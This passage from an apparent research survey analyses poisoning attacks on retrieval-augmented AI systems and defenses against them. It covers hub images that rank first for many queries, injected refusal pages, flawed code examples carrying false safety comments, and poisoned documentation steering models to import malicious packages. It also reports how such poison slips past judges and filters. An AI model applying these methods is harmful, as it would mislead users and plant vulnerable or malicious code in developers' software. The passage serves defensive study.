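Poisoned-MRAG's 98% is not directly comparable with the 97% that PoisonedRAG achieved on Natural Questions, even though both attacks added five items per question. Poisoned-MRAG's database held 481,782 image–text pairs, while PoisonedRAG's held about 2.7 million passages. The questions, retrievers and answering models also differed.

Liu and colleagues ran an adapted version of PoisonedRAG on the same image–text database, and their own attack did better. This shows that an attack written for passages transfers imperfectly to pairs, as it does to graphs. Because both attacks targeted pairs, the result leaves open whether pairs are harder to poison than passages.

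Edemacu and Shokri suggest that a picture makes false text more believable by giving the claim visual support. This is plausible, but the one-in-nine figure suggests almost the opposite. They didn't test the same captions without the pictures, so their results can't show which is right.

Liang and colleagues compared text and image attacks on the same questions, but only on how often a text check would block them. The check blocked every PoisonedEye sample and many from PoisonedRAG and MM-PoisonRAG, but only 22.8% of the captions generated from Vis-Poison's pictures. Moving the falsehood into the picture clearly helps it get past a text filter. The comparison doesn't show that the picture would mislead more users than the text if the system had no filter.

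A proper comparison would put the same facts in two stores, one of plain passages and one of captioned pictures, and poison each with the same number of items. MultimodalQA would be a reasonable place to start because it already contains questions about both text and pictures. The experimenter would still need questions that a passage and a photograph can answer equally well, which excludes many of the questions people want pictures for.

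## Single images that surface for many questions, and defenses for image retrieval

The attacks on chosen questions need a new picture or caption for each one, but in a joint embedding, one picture can rank first for thousands of unrelated questions. GRAGPoison affects several questions in a graph by falsifying a relation they share, whereas a picture only has to be close to all the questions in the embedding space.

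### Why one picture can be close to many questions

Suppose vectors have only two dimensions, so we can describe each one by its angle. Question A, about bicycles, is at 20°, and question B, about cakes, is at −20°. Their correct photographs are at 70° and −70°. The attacker places a picture at 0°, halfway between the questions. The table shows the cosine similarities.

| Picture | Question A | Question B |
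|---|---|---|
| Bicycle photograph (70°) | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Cake photograph (−70°) | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Attacker's picture (0°) | **0.94** | **0.94** |

The search works well until the attacker adds a picture that scores higher than both photographs. It scores higher because the photographs are far from their own questions. If they were at 25° and −25°, each would have a similarity of 0.996 with its question, and the attacker's picture would score lower.

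CLIP and similar encoders place image vectors in one region and text vectors in another, a separation researchers call the modality gap. Training only requires a caption to be closer to its own image than to other images, so a caption and its image can still be far apart.

Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, measured the similarities in ImageBind, an encoder for images, text and sound. (This is a different group from the one that poisoned graph embeddings.) A photograph and its own caption have an average similarity of 0.311, while a random photograph and caption have 0.014. Two random captions have 0.219, which is low but enough for an attack. Let m be the average of N question vectors, each of length 1. The average cosine between m and the questions equals the length of m, and

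|m|² = 1/N + (1 − 1/N) · c

where c is the average similarity between two different questions. When N is large, the length is about √c, or 0.47 for these captions. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.454. A picture at that average would be closer to a typical caption than the caption's own photograph is. Their altered pictures reached only 0.392, but that was still above 0.311.

### One picture against 25,000 searches

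Zhang and colleagues made an image that surfaces for many searches by slightly changing the pixels of an ordinary photograph, which moved its vector toward the average vector of 100 captions. They searched 5,000 photographs with 25,000 captions, and a single altered image ranked first for 21,136 of the searches. Some unaltered photographs, known as hubs, also turn up for many unrelated searches, but the most frequent one ranked first only 102 times.

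Across 100 such attacks, the share of searches that ranked the correct photograph first dropped from 48.4% to 10.9%. The share that ranked it in the top ten only dropped from 81.0% to 79.8%, because one poisoned picture takes only one place. A system that gives its model several pictures would therefore usually still include the right one. The experiment measured only rankings, so it can't show how often the poison would change an answer.

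An attacker can also target one topic. Images aimed at a group of similar captions ranked first for every search in the group but for only 8.6% of the original searches. This narrower reach makes them harder to notice than an image that appears everywhere.

Searches that used a photograph instead of text were harder to poison, since there is no modality gap to exploit when the query and the results are both images. With one OpenCLIP model, the attacker's picture ranked first for only 4.1% of these searches, though it reached the top ten for 90.7%.

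### MM-PoisonRAG's global attack

Ha and colleagues tested whether this kind of picture also spoils answers. Their global attack starts from random noise instead of a photograph and has two versions:

- **Five pairs:** the attacker knows only the retriever. They move the images toward the average question and add captions that claim to be relevant to everything.
- **One pair:** the attacker knows every model. They adjust one image to rank highly, make the reranker accept it and make the answering model say "sorry".

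The table gives results for CLIP and LLaVA without reranking. "Evidence" is the share of the correct image–text pairs that the system retrieved.

| Attack | MultimodalQA evidence | MultimodalQA accuracy | WebQA evidence | WebQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 59.2% | 60.3% | 26.0% |
| Five pairs | 1.6% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 13.4% |
| One pair | 5.6% | 9.6% | 44.9% | 0.4% |

Ha and colleagues conclude that an attacker with little access can do the most damage, but the two versions of the attack also have different budgets. The system retrieves two pairs for each WebQA question, so five poisoned pairs can fill both places, while one pair leaves room for genuine evidence. The single pair still did more harm to WebQA answers. The attacker had optimized it to make LLaVA say "sorry", whereas the five pairs displace the evidence but don't control what LLaVA writes. WebQA answers are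 scored by matching key terms in the correct answer, and some of LLaVA's guesses under the five-pair attack may still have matched.

The paper's headline result, 0% accuracy from one pair, comes from WebQA with a different model, Qwen-VL-Chat, which answered only 22.7% of the questions correctly before the attack. Ha and colleagues also optimized the images on the questions they used for testing. Zhang and colleagues' result suggests that such images would at least rank highly for new questions too.

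When LLaVA did the reranking and Qwen-VL-Chat wrote the answers, the one-pair attack lowered MultimodalQA accuracy by only two to five points, even though the attacker had optimized the image for that combination. On WebQA, it still cut accuracy from 21.7% to 5.8% when the reranker saw captions. The five-pair attack worked even with two different models, because all five candidates that reached the reranker could be poisoned.

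### Transfer to other retrievers

An attacker who doesn't know the target retriever can optimize an image on a public retriever and hope it also works on the target. Ha and colleagues say their global attack transfers less well from CLIP to OpenCLIP than their attack on single questions does. They show this in a plot of the embeddings but report no success rates for the transferred global attack.

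The attack on single questions probably transfers better than the global attack because its pictures are relevant to begin with, while a global picture that starts as noise has no relevant content. On MultimodalQA without reranking, OpenCLIP retrieved 44.8% of the poisoned pictures before any pixel changes and 52.8% after the attacker optimized their pixels for CLIP. Most of the success in this test therefore came from what the pictures showed. The pixel changes helped much more when a weaker language model wrote the captions, raising the rate from 24.8% to 69.6%.

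Zhang and colleagues found that their images transferred to other encoders either very well or hardly at all. The transferred images ranked first for about 77% of searches on ImageBind and 76% on an OpenCLIP model with a vision transformer, but for at most 0.2% on AudioCLIP and an OpenCLIP model with an older design. The two vulnerable encoders perform almost identically on clean searches, and ImageBind's developers built it from an OpenCLIP model, so these results may be closer to one success repeated on the same encoder than to two independent successes.

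An attacker can also refine a picture by repeatedly submitting it to the target's embedding service. With up to 100,000 submissions, the picture ranked first for at most 5% of searches.

### When the stored images are pages

Some systems preserve a document's charts and tables by storing a screenshot of each page instead of extracting its text. In *One Pic is All it Takes*, Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025) added one poisoned page to collections of these screenshots. Their main test used 1,000 pages and 100 questions about artificial intelligence.

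The attacker slightly alters the pixels of an irrelevant page to reduce two quantities at once:

L = 2 · L_R + L_G

L_R falls as the page gets closer to the target questions and farther from the others. L_G falls as the answering model becomes more likely to give the attacker's reply to the target questions and the correct answer to the others. In the general attack, every question is a target and the attacker's reply is a refusal. Shereen and colleagues tested that attack on questions they had not used to make the page.

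The table shows how often the poisoned page ranked first when the attacker knew all the models. Each range covers three answering models. Unlike CLIP, ColPali and GME were trained to retrieve document pages.

| Questions targeted | CLIP | ColPali | GME |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 100% | 40%–60% | 60%–80% |
| Five on related subjects | 80%–88% | 12%–20% | 20%–24% |
| All | 90%–98% | 0% | 0% |

ColPali and GME resisted the attack on many questions but not the attack on a single question. Each single-question figure comes from only five runs, so 60% means three successes. On a second collection, made up of restaurant companies' sustainability reports, the image targeting a single question ranked first every time with all three retrievers.

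Shereen and colleagues attribute the difference to the modality gap. In their plots, CLIP's embeddings of questions and pages form separate clusters, but those of ColPali and GME overlap. Where they overlap, an attacker can still move a page close to one question, but no single position is close to all the questions.

ColPali's scoring also helps it resist the attack. It gives each question and page many vectors, finds the best match on the page for each part of the question, and adds up the scores of those matches. When Shereen and colleagues replaced the best match with an average, the general attack ranked first for 25% of questions instead of 0%. The scoring can't be the whole explanation, since GME uses one vector per page and also resisted the attack.

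CLIP was a poor document retriever even without poisoning. It ranked a relevant page first for 21% of questions, compared with 67% for ColPali and 58% for GME, so the attacker's page had weaker competition. The answering models offered little protection. When the experimenters gave them the poisoned page regardless of its rank, they repeated the planted refusal nearly word for word in eight of the nine combinations of models.

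Pages optimized for one retriever never reached the top five of another, even when they targeted a single question. Images made by commercial generators did better, with those from Gemini 2.5 Flash ranking first in 60% to 100% of single-question runs and those from GPT-5 in 20% to 40%. But GPT-5's images were much better at changing the answer, scoring 0.63 to 0.88 on a scale where 1 means the output matches the attacker's answer word for word. Gemini's scored 0.40 to 0.55, about the same as attacks that had failed completely (0.46). Failed attacks score this high because a false answer often shares most of its wording with the true one. Neither generator produced a page that worked for all questions.

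### Lowering the score of pictures that match everything

The most direct defense looks for pictures that match too many questions. Query-bank normalization keeps a bank of typical questions and compares each picture with them. If the top-ranked picture for a new question was also among the top results for at least one question in the bank, the system recalculates its score as

exp(β · s) / Σ exp(β · pᵢ)

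where s is the picture's similarity to the new question, pᵢ is its similarity to the i-th question in the bank, and β controls how strong the correction is.

Suppose β is 20 and the bank has four questions. A poisoned picture with a similarity of 0.39 to every question scores 0.25. A genuine photograph has a similarity of 0.31 to the new question and to one similar question in the bank, and 0.01 to the other three. It scores 0.99, so it now ranks well above the poisoned picture.

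In Zhang and colleagues' tests, this defense kept their general attack from ever ranking first. It also slightly improved clean searches, because it lowered the scores of natural hubs. The drawback is extra computation, since the system must update its records whenever someone adds a picture. If it updates only once a day, a new poisoned picture can work until the next update. A faster version of the defense left a poisoned picture in the top ten for 45.2% of searches.

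The defense mostly failed to stop images aimed at one topic. Images aimed at a group of similar captions still ranked first for 95.3% of the group's searches, probably because a bank of typical questions contains few on any one topic. An attacker who expects this defense could choose a narrower target.

### What other defenses cost and stop

The table compares defenses on clean questions, against attackers who ignore the defense, and against attackers who design the poison to get past it.

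| Defense | Cost on clean questions | Attacker who ignores it | Attacker who expects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-bank normalization (Zhang and colleagues) | None: correct photograph first rises from 48.4% to 49.9% | Poison first falls from 85.1% to 0% | Not tested |
| Compressing, blurring or distorting images (Zhang and colleagues) | Correct result first falls by 14.1% on average | Not reported | Poison first for 24.6% |
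| Caption–image consistency check (Ha and colleagues) | Rejects 5% of genuine pairs | Catches 0% | Not tested |
| Second model as judge (Shereen and colleagues) | Not reported | Two of three judges accept at most 3% | Judges accept 79%–100% |
| Rewording the question (Shereen and colleagues) | Relevant page first falls by 4 to 7 points | General attack on CLIP still first for 93%–96% | Not tested |

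Preprocessing images by compressing or blurring them can remove small pixel changes, but it also removes detail that the retriever needs. Zhang and colleagues regard these defenses as failures because an attacker can prepare for them. However, the defense still made the attack less effective on ImageBind, where the prepared attacker's image ranked first for 24.6% of searches, compared with 85.1% without the defense. The newer attack by Liang and colleagues changes what a photograph visibly shows, so compression would probably do little against it.

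Ha and colleagues tested a consistency check set to reject the 5% of genuine pairs whose image and caption matched least well. It caught none of the poisoned pairs, which evidently matched better than many genuine ones. This is probably because the attacker generates the picture from the false caption in one attack and moves the picture toward text in general in the other. In their 2026 attack, Edemacu and Shokri choose false captions specifically to pass such a check, and they report that the check doesn't meaningfully reduce the damage.

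A second detector looked for surprising text or signs of altered pixels. It caught 7% to 10% of the pairs aimed at single questions but only 3% to 4% of the global ones, and it also flagged about 5% of genuine pairs. None of these automatic checks tested for the obviously odd appearance of the global images, which start as random noise, though a person looking through the collection might well notice one.

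A reranker gave some protection against the one-pair global attack. With LLaVA as both reranker and generator, accuracy under attack on MultimodalQA was 18.4% when the reranker saw images and captions, compared with 9.6% without reranking. Reranking also lowered clean accuracy from 59.2% to 56.8%. The 18.4% figure is for an attacker who knew about the reranker and had optimized the image to fool it.

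One defense uses a second model to judge the retrieved page and the answer. Shereen and colleagues tested three such judges, asking each whether the page and the answer were relevant to the question and whether the answer agreed with the page. Two judges rejected nearly every attack, but the third, SmolVLM, often accepted irrelevant pages. An attacker who optimized a page for a particular judge could get past that judge, but not the others. Shereen and colleagues conclude that judging doesn't make these systems robust. Their results suggest it may still help if the attacker can't find out which judge the system uses, although they don't report how many good answers the judges would reject.

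Retrieving five pages instead of one stopped attacks designed for one page. When the attacker prepared for five, the average similarity between the model's reply and the planted one rose back to 0.54–0.57 with CLIP but stayed near zero with ColPali and GME. The table's score of 0.98 for ColPali on the general attack with one page retrieved may be a mistake. ColPali never ranked the poisoned page first in the main experiment, and the score almost matches the one for a page forced into the prompt.

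**Duplicate detection and purification.** Liu and colleagues found that removing duplicates weakened the version of their attack that stores the user's own photograph several times, but not the version that alters different pictures. Purification, which tries to remove pixel changes from an image, weakened the second version but not the first, and it needed a lot of computing power. Searching by image or text separately lowered attack success but also made the system less useful. Duplicate detection can't stop an attack that adds only one picture, because there is no second copy.

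## Unsafe examples in code retrieval

A program based on an unsafe example can still serve its purpose, unlike an answer based on a false fact. Lin and colleagues point out that the attacker needs the program to work, because a developer would discard broken code and the flaw would never reach the finished software.

Older attacks on code search tampered with the search model, for instance by poisoning its training data so that a particular word in a query made flawed code rank higher. The attacks below only add material for the system to retrieve and don't change any model.

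### A flaw that ordinary tests miss

*CodePoisonRAG* gives the example of a function that lets users download log files. The user supplies a file name, and the function returns that file from the log folder. The safe version first checks that the name doesn't lead out of the folder. The poisoned version replaces this check with a step that only removes spaces from the ends of the name. Someone can then supply a name that leads elsewhere and read other files on the server, perhaps including one that holds passwords. Programmers call this flaw path traversal.

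A developer might test the two versions like this:

| What the tester requests | Safe version | Poisoned version |
|---|---|---|
| A log file that exists | Sends the file | Sends the file |
| A log file that doesn't exist | Reports an error | Reports an error |
| A file outside the log folder | Refuses | Sends the file |

Most functional tests resemble the first two rows, because they check that the program does its job. Only the third test reveals the flaw, and a developer would have to think of the attack before writing it.

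### How Lin and colleagues set up their tests

Lin and colleagues took 12,053 functions in C, C++, Java and Python from ReposVul, a collection of real security fixes. Each function had a flawed version and a repaired one. The repaired versions formed the clean library, and the flawed versions served as the attacker's poison. For functions that had no description, a DeepSeek model wrote one from the repaired version. The descriptions served as the developers' requests.

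Four models generated the code. GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B are general models, and CodeLlama 13B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B specialize in code. The retriever was either JINA, which compares embeddings, or BM25, which matches words. In the main tests, the model received one retrieved example.

Lin and colleagues then used a DeepSeek model to judge which of the generated programs had flaws. Conventional analysis software struggles to compile such programs because they are single functions without the surrounding code. The model first described what had gone wrong in known vulnerabilities, then looked for the same patterns in the new code. People checked a sample of its verdicts and agreed with 72% of those on C++ and 84% of those on Python, with C and Java in between.

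### One flawed example per request

In the first setting, the attacker knows the request and adds the flawed functions that match it best. They choose these with their own retriever because they don't know which one the system uses. The table shows the share of generated programs that the judge considered vulnerable.

| Model | JINA, no poison | JINA, one example | JINA, nine examples | BM25, no poison | BM25, one example | BM25, nine examples |
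|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 42% | 47% | 27% | 30% | 33% |
| Llama 3 | 18% | 34% | 37% | 22% | 28% | 33% |
| CodeLlama | 29% | 48% | 53% | 27% | 33% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 25% | 44% | 50% | 28% | 33% | 35% |

In the most quoted result, one poisoned example raised the share of CodeLlama's programs that were vulnerable from 29% to 48%. That 19-point increase is large for one function. JINA retrieved a flawed example for only 38% of the requests, so the poison made the program vulnerable in about half of the cases it reached.

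The BM25 results are harder to believe. With nine poisoned examples, BM25 retrieved a flawed one for only 7% of requests, yet the share of vulnerable programs from Llama 3 rose by 11 percentage points. A flawed example can only affect the code for requests where it was retrieved, so something else must explain at least four of those points. Inconsistent verdicts from the judge are one possibility.

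The judge's mistakes may also hide part of the effect with JINA. Lin and colleagues tested the judge on the flawed and repaired versions of every function. Its reported precision and recall imply that it caught 72% to 80% of the flawed versions, depending on the language, and wrongly flagged 12% to 19% of the repaired ones. If v is the true share of vulnerable programs, s the share of them that the judge catches and w the share of safe programs that it wrongly flags, the judge will report

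m = s·v + w·(1 − v)

For this mix of languages, s averages roughly 0.74 and w roughly 0.14. CodeLlama's 29% and 48% would then correspond to true shares of about 25% and 57%, a gap of 32 points instead of 19. These values of s and w come from the original functions. On the generated programs that people checked, the judge caught a similar share of the flaws (about 77% for the same mix of languages), but it wrongly flagged about 23% of the safe programs, a rate inferred from its scores. With these rates, CodeLlama's true shares would be roughly 11% and 46%, a gap of about 35 points. That sample contained only 360 programs, all written by GPT-4o.

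The experiment also made copying unusually easy. The library contained the repaired version of the function each request described, whereas developers rarely ask for a function that the library already contains. JINA ranked the repaired version first for 79% of requests, although the search often had to choose between it and an almost identical flawed version. The models' code then stayed close to the retrieved examples. With JINA, its similarity to the repaired function was 0.60 to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.16 to 0.24 with BM25.

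When the retrieved example was very similar to the request, 53% of programs were vulnerable, compared with 28% when the two had little in common. Part of that gap arises because searches that found only dissimilar examples rarely returned a flawed one. Giving the models three examples instead of one raised the average share of vulnerable programs from 46% to 49% with the JINA retriever. The programming language made almost no difference with that retriever, but the type of flaw mattered. Among requests that retrieved a flawed example, 79% of programs were vulnerable when the flaw was cross-site request forgery (in which another website makes a logged-in user's browser send an unwanted command), compared with 36% when it was unsafe file uploads.

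### When the attacker doesn't know the requests

In the second setting, the attacker can read the library but not the requests. They group similar functions together, pick the most typical ones in each group and add the closest flawed function for each. With JINA, poison equal to 20% of the library (about 2,400 examples) raised CodeLlama's share of vulnerable programs from 29% to 36%, and poison equal to 80% raised it to 47%.

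Lin and colleagues conclude that keeping requests secret makes poisoning much harder, because the attacker needed 9,642 examples to get flawed code retrieved about as often as with a single example in the first setting. But that single example attacks only one request. Attacking all 12,053 requests one at a time could take 12,053 examples, so attacking without seeing the requests was no less efficient overall. This is probably because every request described a function in the library, so an attacker who could read the library already knew roughly what the requests contained.

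A later paper from largely the same team, *Give LLMs a Security Course* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), avoids this problem by keeping the ReposVul library but taking its requests from CyberSecEval, a separate security benchmark. Poisoning 10% of the library without knowing the requests lowered the share of secure programs by less than one percentage point on average. Five flawed examples chosen for each known request lowered it by about ten points. Keeping the requests secret seems to help a great deal when an attacker can't infer them from the library.

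### CodePoisonRAG and its clean control

Lin and colleagues' attacker could only choose among existing flawed functions. The attacker in *CodePoisonRAG* picks a task and a type of flaw, then removes the protection from a safe function for that task. A comment in the code falsely claims that the danger has been dealt with, for instance that the function validates all file names.

The experiment added 85 of these snippets, 65 in Java and 20 in C, to 12,053 clean entries from ReposVul. They covered ten classes of weakness, including path traversal, SQL injection, cross-site scripting (a page displays a user's text without making it harmless) and several ways of writing past the end of a block of memory. Each request had one poisoned snippet. The system searched with JINA embeddings, reranked the results and gave the model the top three. Every poisoned snippet reached the top three for its request.

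The researchers counted an attack as successful if another language model, GLM-5.1, flagged the chosen flaw in the model's main block of code. As a control, they replaced each poisoned snippet with a safe counterpart and measured how often the same flaw still appeared. They ran the control only on Code Llama.

| Model and library | C | Java | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B, poisoned | 18 of 20 | 50 of 65 | 68 of 85 (80%) |
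| Code Llama 13B, poisoned | 20 of 20 | 59 of 65 | 79 of 85 (93%) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B, poisoned | 12 of 20 | 56 of 65 | 68 of 85 (80%) |
| Code Llama 13B, safe counterparts | 1 of 20 | 24 of 65 | 25 of 85 (29%) |

Poisoning accounts for nearly all of Code Llama's flaws in C. In Java, more than a third of its programs had the flaw even when the library offered a safe example. The effect was smallest for deserialization, in which a program rebuilds an object from data that may come from an untrusted source. Code Llama wrote unsafe deserialization code on 5 of 10 requests with poison and 3 of 10 without. Qwen and DeepSeek-Coder probably also produced some of these flaws without poisoning, but the experiment can't show how many.

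The control may be less closely matched than it sounds. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, Qwen's code scored 0.594 against the poisoned snippets and 0.169 against the safe functions those snippets came from. If the two versions differed by a single line, the generated code would resemble both about equally. Many of the poisoned snippets must therefore be substantial rewrites, and the safe functions may have suited the requests less well. Still, this mismatch could hardly explain a rise from 25 flawed programs to 79.

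The false safety comments contributed little to the attack. Without them, it still worked on 77 of 85 requests with Code Llama. Rewording the requests also made little difference (78 of 85). The choice of judge mattered much more. DeepSeek-Coder found the flaw in all 85 of Qwen's programs, while GLM-5.1 found it in 68.

The poison had a limited effect on other requests. Of 50 CyberSecEval tasks that the attacker hadn't planned for, 8 retrieved a poisoned snippet and 6 of those produced flawed code. These tasks weren't also run without the poison, so some of the six might have been flawed anyway.

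*CodePoisonRAG* reports a 97% success rate on the four types of flaw it shares with Lin and colleagues' study, compared with 67% in that study. The two studies used different requests, judges and numbers of retrieved examples, and Lin and colleagues' figures include the weaker BM25 retriever, so the difference doesn't show that the newer poison is better.

All three models in *CodePoisonRAG* are small enough to run on a single laptop, and the largest in the first study was GPT-4o. A current frontier model might recognize more of the flaws. The models that Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues tested accepted plainly insecure code as a company's usual practice at most 20% of the time.

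### Documentation that recommends a malicious package

Generated code can also lead to an attack even when the code itself is harmless. Most programs import packages, which are ready-made code that the developer downloads. In *ImportSnare*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) studied an attacker who uploads a malicious package to a public site such as PyPI, the usual source for Python, and plants documentation that recommends it. If the model follows the recommendation, the developer has to install the package, which contains the attacker's code, before the program will run.

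The attacker starts with genuine documentation and adds short strings of characters, found by an automatic search, that move the document's embedding closer to a few typical questions so that it ranks higher. The attacker also adds comments to the sample code that describe the malicious package as a safer or more complete version of the real one. The attacker doesn't need to know the exact questions users will ask or have access to the target models.

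The table shows how often the generated code imported the attacker's package, for a selection of the package names in the study.

| Package name | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| matplotlib_safe (Python) | 67.7% | 9.7% | 27.4% | 25.8% |
| pandas_v2 (Python) | 36.0% | 38.4% | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| malware_seaborn (Python) | 53.3% | 46.7% | 53.3% | 26.7% |
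| requstss (Python) | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| rsscraper (Rust) | 63.3% | 67.3% | 65.3% | 95.9% |
| uuid_safe (JavaScript) | 10.3% | 1.3% | 10.3% | 5.1% |

These figures are easier to interpret than the vulnerability rates, because without the poison a model would have little reason to import a package called matplotlib_safe. But the paper's headline figure of more than 50% for popular libraries such as matplotlib and seaborn applies to only some combinations. For matplotlib_safe, only one of six target models exceeded 50%. The seaborn percentages are all consistent with a set of 15 questions, so 53.3% would be eight answers.

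Getting the poisoned documents retrieved was easier than getting the models to import the packages. For matplotlib_safe, an average of 7.4 of the ten retrieved documents were poisoned, yet GPT-4o imported the package less than a tenth of the time. Misspelled names such as requstss are a common trick in ordinary package attacks, but the models often corrected them. Some models nevertheless accepted a name that contained the word "malware".

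The attack's success also depends on the retriever. The attacker designed the strings for one retriever, and when the system used that retriever, GPT-4o mini imported pandas_v2 for 36% of questions. With three other retrievers, the rates were 30%, 15% and 1%.

### CodeGuarder

Most defenses try to keep poison out of the prompt, but CodeGuarder, the defense in *Give LLMs a Security Course*, leaves the examples in place and adds security advice next to them. A language model prepares the advice by reading past vulnerabilities and recording what the code was for, what went wrong and how the developers fixed it.

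When a request arrives, a model splits it into smaller tasks, such as setting aside memory and copying text into it. The system then finds the closest advice for each small task. Too much advice could confuse the model, so CodeGuarder ranks the tasks by risk:

W = Σ w

The sum adds a weight w for each piece of advice found for the task. Each weight is the share of security problems in AI-written code that are of the type the advice covers, according to an earlier study. Null-pointer errors, in which a program uses a memory address that points to nothing, have a weight of 0.40, and buffer overflows have a weight of 0.26. Types that the study doesn't list have a weight of 0.01. A task with advice on two null-pointer errors and one buffer overflow scores 1.06, while one with advice on three unlisted problems scores 0.03. The advice for the five highest-scoring tasks goes into the prompt.

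The table gives the average share of secure programs across GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder.

| Library | Without CodeGuarder | With CodeGuarder |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 60.8% | 73.1% |
| Five flawed examples for each known request | 50.6% | 66.5% |
| Blind poisoning, 10% of the library | 60.1% | 73.2% |

A poisoned library with the defense on led to fewer vulnerable programs than a clean library with the defense off. But about a third of the programs were still vulnerable, including nearly half of those in Java. The paper's headline improvement of 31.5% under the stronger attack is relative to the starting rate, and the absolute improvement is 16 percentage points.

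CodeGuarder's benefit also varied by type of flaw. In tests with DeepSeek-V3, it prevented 89% of errors in a broad class of memory bugs and 36% of SQL injections, but only 8% of path traversals. It helped less in programming languages it had no advice for. In Rust, it raised the share of secure programs under the stronger attack only from 38.7% to 40.7%.

*CodePoisonRAG* reports less favorable results for CodeGuarder. With the defense on, the paper's attack still worked on 40% of requests with Qwen, 60% with DeepSeek-Coder and 71% with Code Llama. The Code Llama rate is well above the 29% from the clean control without any defense. CodeGuarder may even have had an advantage in this test, because its advice and the poisoned snippets both came from ReposVul. Lin and colleagues deliberately avoided such overlap by taking their poison from a different dataset, since shared data would make the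 poison easier to counter.

The advice roughly doubled the length of the exchange and increased the average time per request from 5.2 to 9.2 seconds.

### What running the code can and cannot catch

The most obvious advantage of code over prose is that it can be tested by running it. But none of these papers measured how many poisoned programs a set of tests would stop. In the CodeGuarder study, Lin and colleagues ran functional tests to check whether the advice broke anything. With the advice, GPT-4o's pass rate went from 72.8% to 73.2% on one benchmark and from 89.0% to 89.6% on another. These benchmarks check only whether the code works, so they can't show whether it is safe.

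Security tests would do better. A company worried about path traversal could automatically test whether each new download function returns files from outside the permitted folder. Such tests would work however the attacker worded the example, but they would catch only the flaws that someone had thought to test for.

Testing a malicious package can make things worse because it runs the attacker's code on the tester's machine. If the package copies the real one's features, every test will still pass. Such tests need a sealed environment that holds nothing valuable.

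### Scanners and trusted package lists

Static analysis software examines code without running it. It can follow a value from where a user supplies it to a dangerous operation, such as opening a file, and warn if nothing makes the value safe on the way. It is well suited to the flaws in *CodePoisonRAG*, because the attack removes the protection between those two points.

However, the scanner needs rules for what counts as protection. In the log-file example, the safe version calls a check that the application's own developers wrote. A scanner that flags code by default and doesn't recognize this check will flag both versions. Accepting any function with "check" in its name would avoid that, but the scanner would then miss a check that does nothing.

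A scanner can nevertheless be accurate when someone has written rules for the kind of code in question. CyberSecEval's detector, which scored the CodeGuarder experiments, has a reported precision of 96%, meaning that 96 of every 100 warnings are correct. It flagged about 39% of programs from the clean library. If 4% of those warnings were wrong, it wrongly flagged roughly 2.5% of safe programs, or slightly more if it missed some flaws, which precision doesn't measure.

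Ye and colleagues tested three common Python scanners, Bandit, Pylint and Flake8, against ImportSnare. They ran the scanners on code that DeepSeek-V3 had written with clean and with poisoned documentation, and found no significant difference in the results. This is unsurprising, because the danger is in the package and the scanners read only the code that imports it. DeepSeek-V3 caught only some of the attacks when asked to look for suspicious material in the documents, the prompt or the output, and Ye and colleagues did not assess false alarms.

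A list of trusted packages is much better suited to stopping this attack. Software can read the import lines and reject any name that isn't on the list, however persuasive the documentation is. Like HE's register of official documents, the list checks only where something comes from, regardless of its content. It would wrongly reject good packages that nobody had approved yet.

Ye and colleagues discuss lists of approved packages but didn't test one. They worry that lists would make models depend even more on a few famous packages. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 100 times to import a machine-learning package, it imported scikit-learn every time, and GPT-4o did so 98 times. For a company that is responsible for its software, greater dependence on famous packages seems a minor drawback. A list can't protect against an approved package that later becomes malicious, or against flawed code that uses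 only approved packages.

### Whether code is easier to defend than prose

Code is easier to check, but checking the library makes poor use of this. On average, Lin and colleagues' judge catches 74% of flawed functions and wrongly flags 14% of safe ones. The table applies these rates to the library in *CodePoisonRAG* and to two hypothetical batches of 1,000 generated programs.

| What the judge checks | Flawed items caught | Safe items flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
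|---|---|---|---|
| Library with 85 poisoned snippets and 12,053 clean ones | 63 | 1,687 | 4% |
| 1,000 programs, a quarter of them flawed | 185 | 105 | 64% |
| 1,000 programs, half of them flawed | 370 | 70 | 84% |

Poisoned snippets are so rare in the library that false alarms far outnumber correct ones, as they do for detectors of false triples. Even if a scanner caught all 85 poisoned snippets and wrongly flagged only 2.5% of clean ones, only about one in five of its flags would be correct. Flaws are far more common in generated programs, with or without poison, so the same judge is useful there. If the shares in the last two rows were calculated with the judge's error rates on the generated programs that people checked, they would be lower, about 53% and 77%.

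Checking the output also works better for code than for prose. A planted passage could satisfy HE's answer check, but a scanner doesn't rely on the retrieved material. Path traversal is a flaw whether or not the library recommends it, so the attacker can't change the standard by adding more poisoned material.

The available detection rates also suggest that poisoned code is easier to detect than poisoned text. The two text filters that Wen and colleagues tried on altered passages caught at most 12% of the poisoned chunks, compared with 74% for the code judge. The comparison favors code because the judge had descriptions of known vulnerabilities, while the text filters had nothing similar. A new kind of code flaw could be as hard to find as a well-written false sentence.

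Wrongly deleting an entry also does less harm in a code library than in a knowledge graph. If the filter deletes a safe example of how to convert a date, the model can probably use another example or write the function without one. A knowledge graph may have only one triple that answers a question, and the system loses that fact if the filter deletes it.
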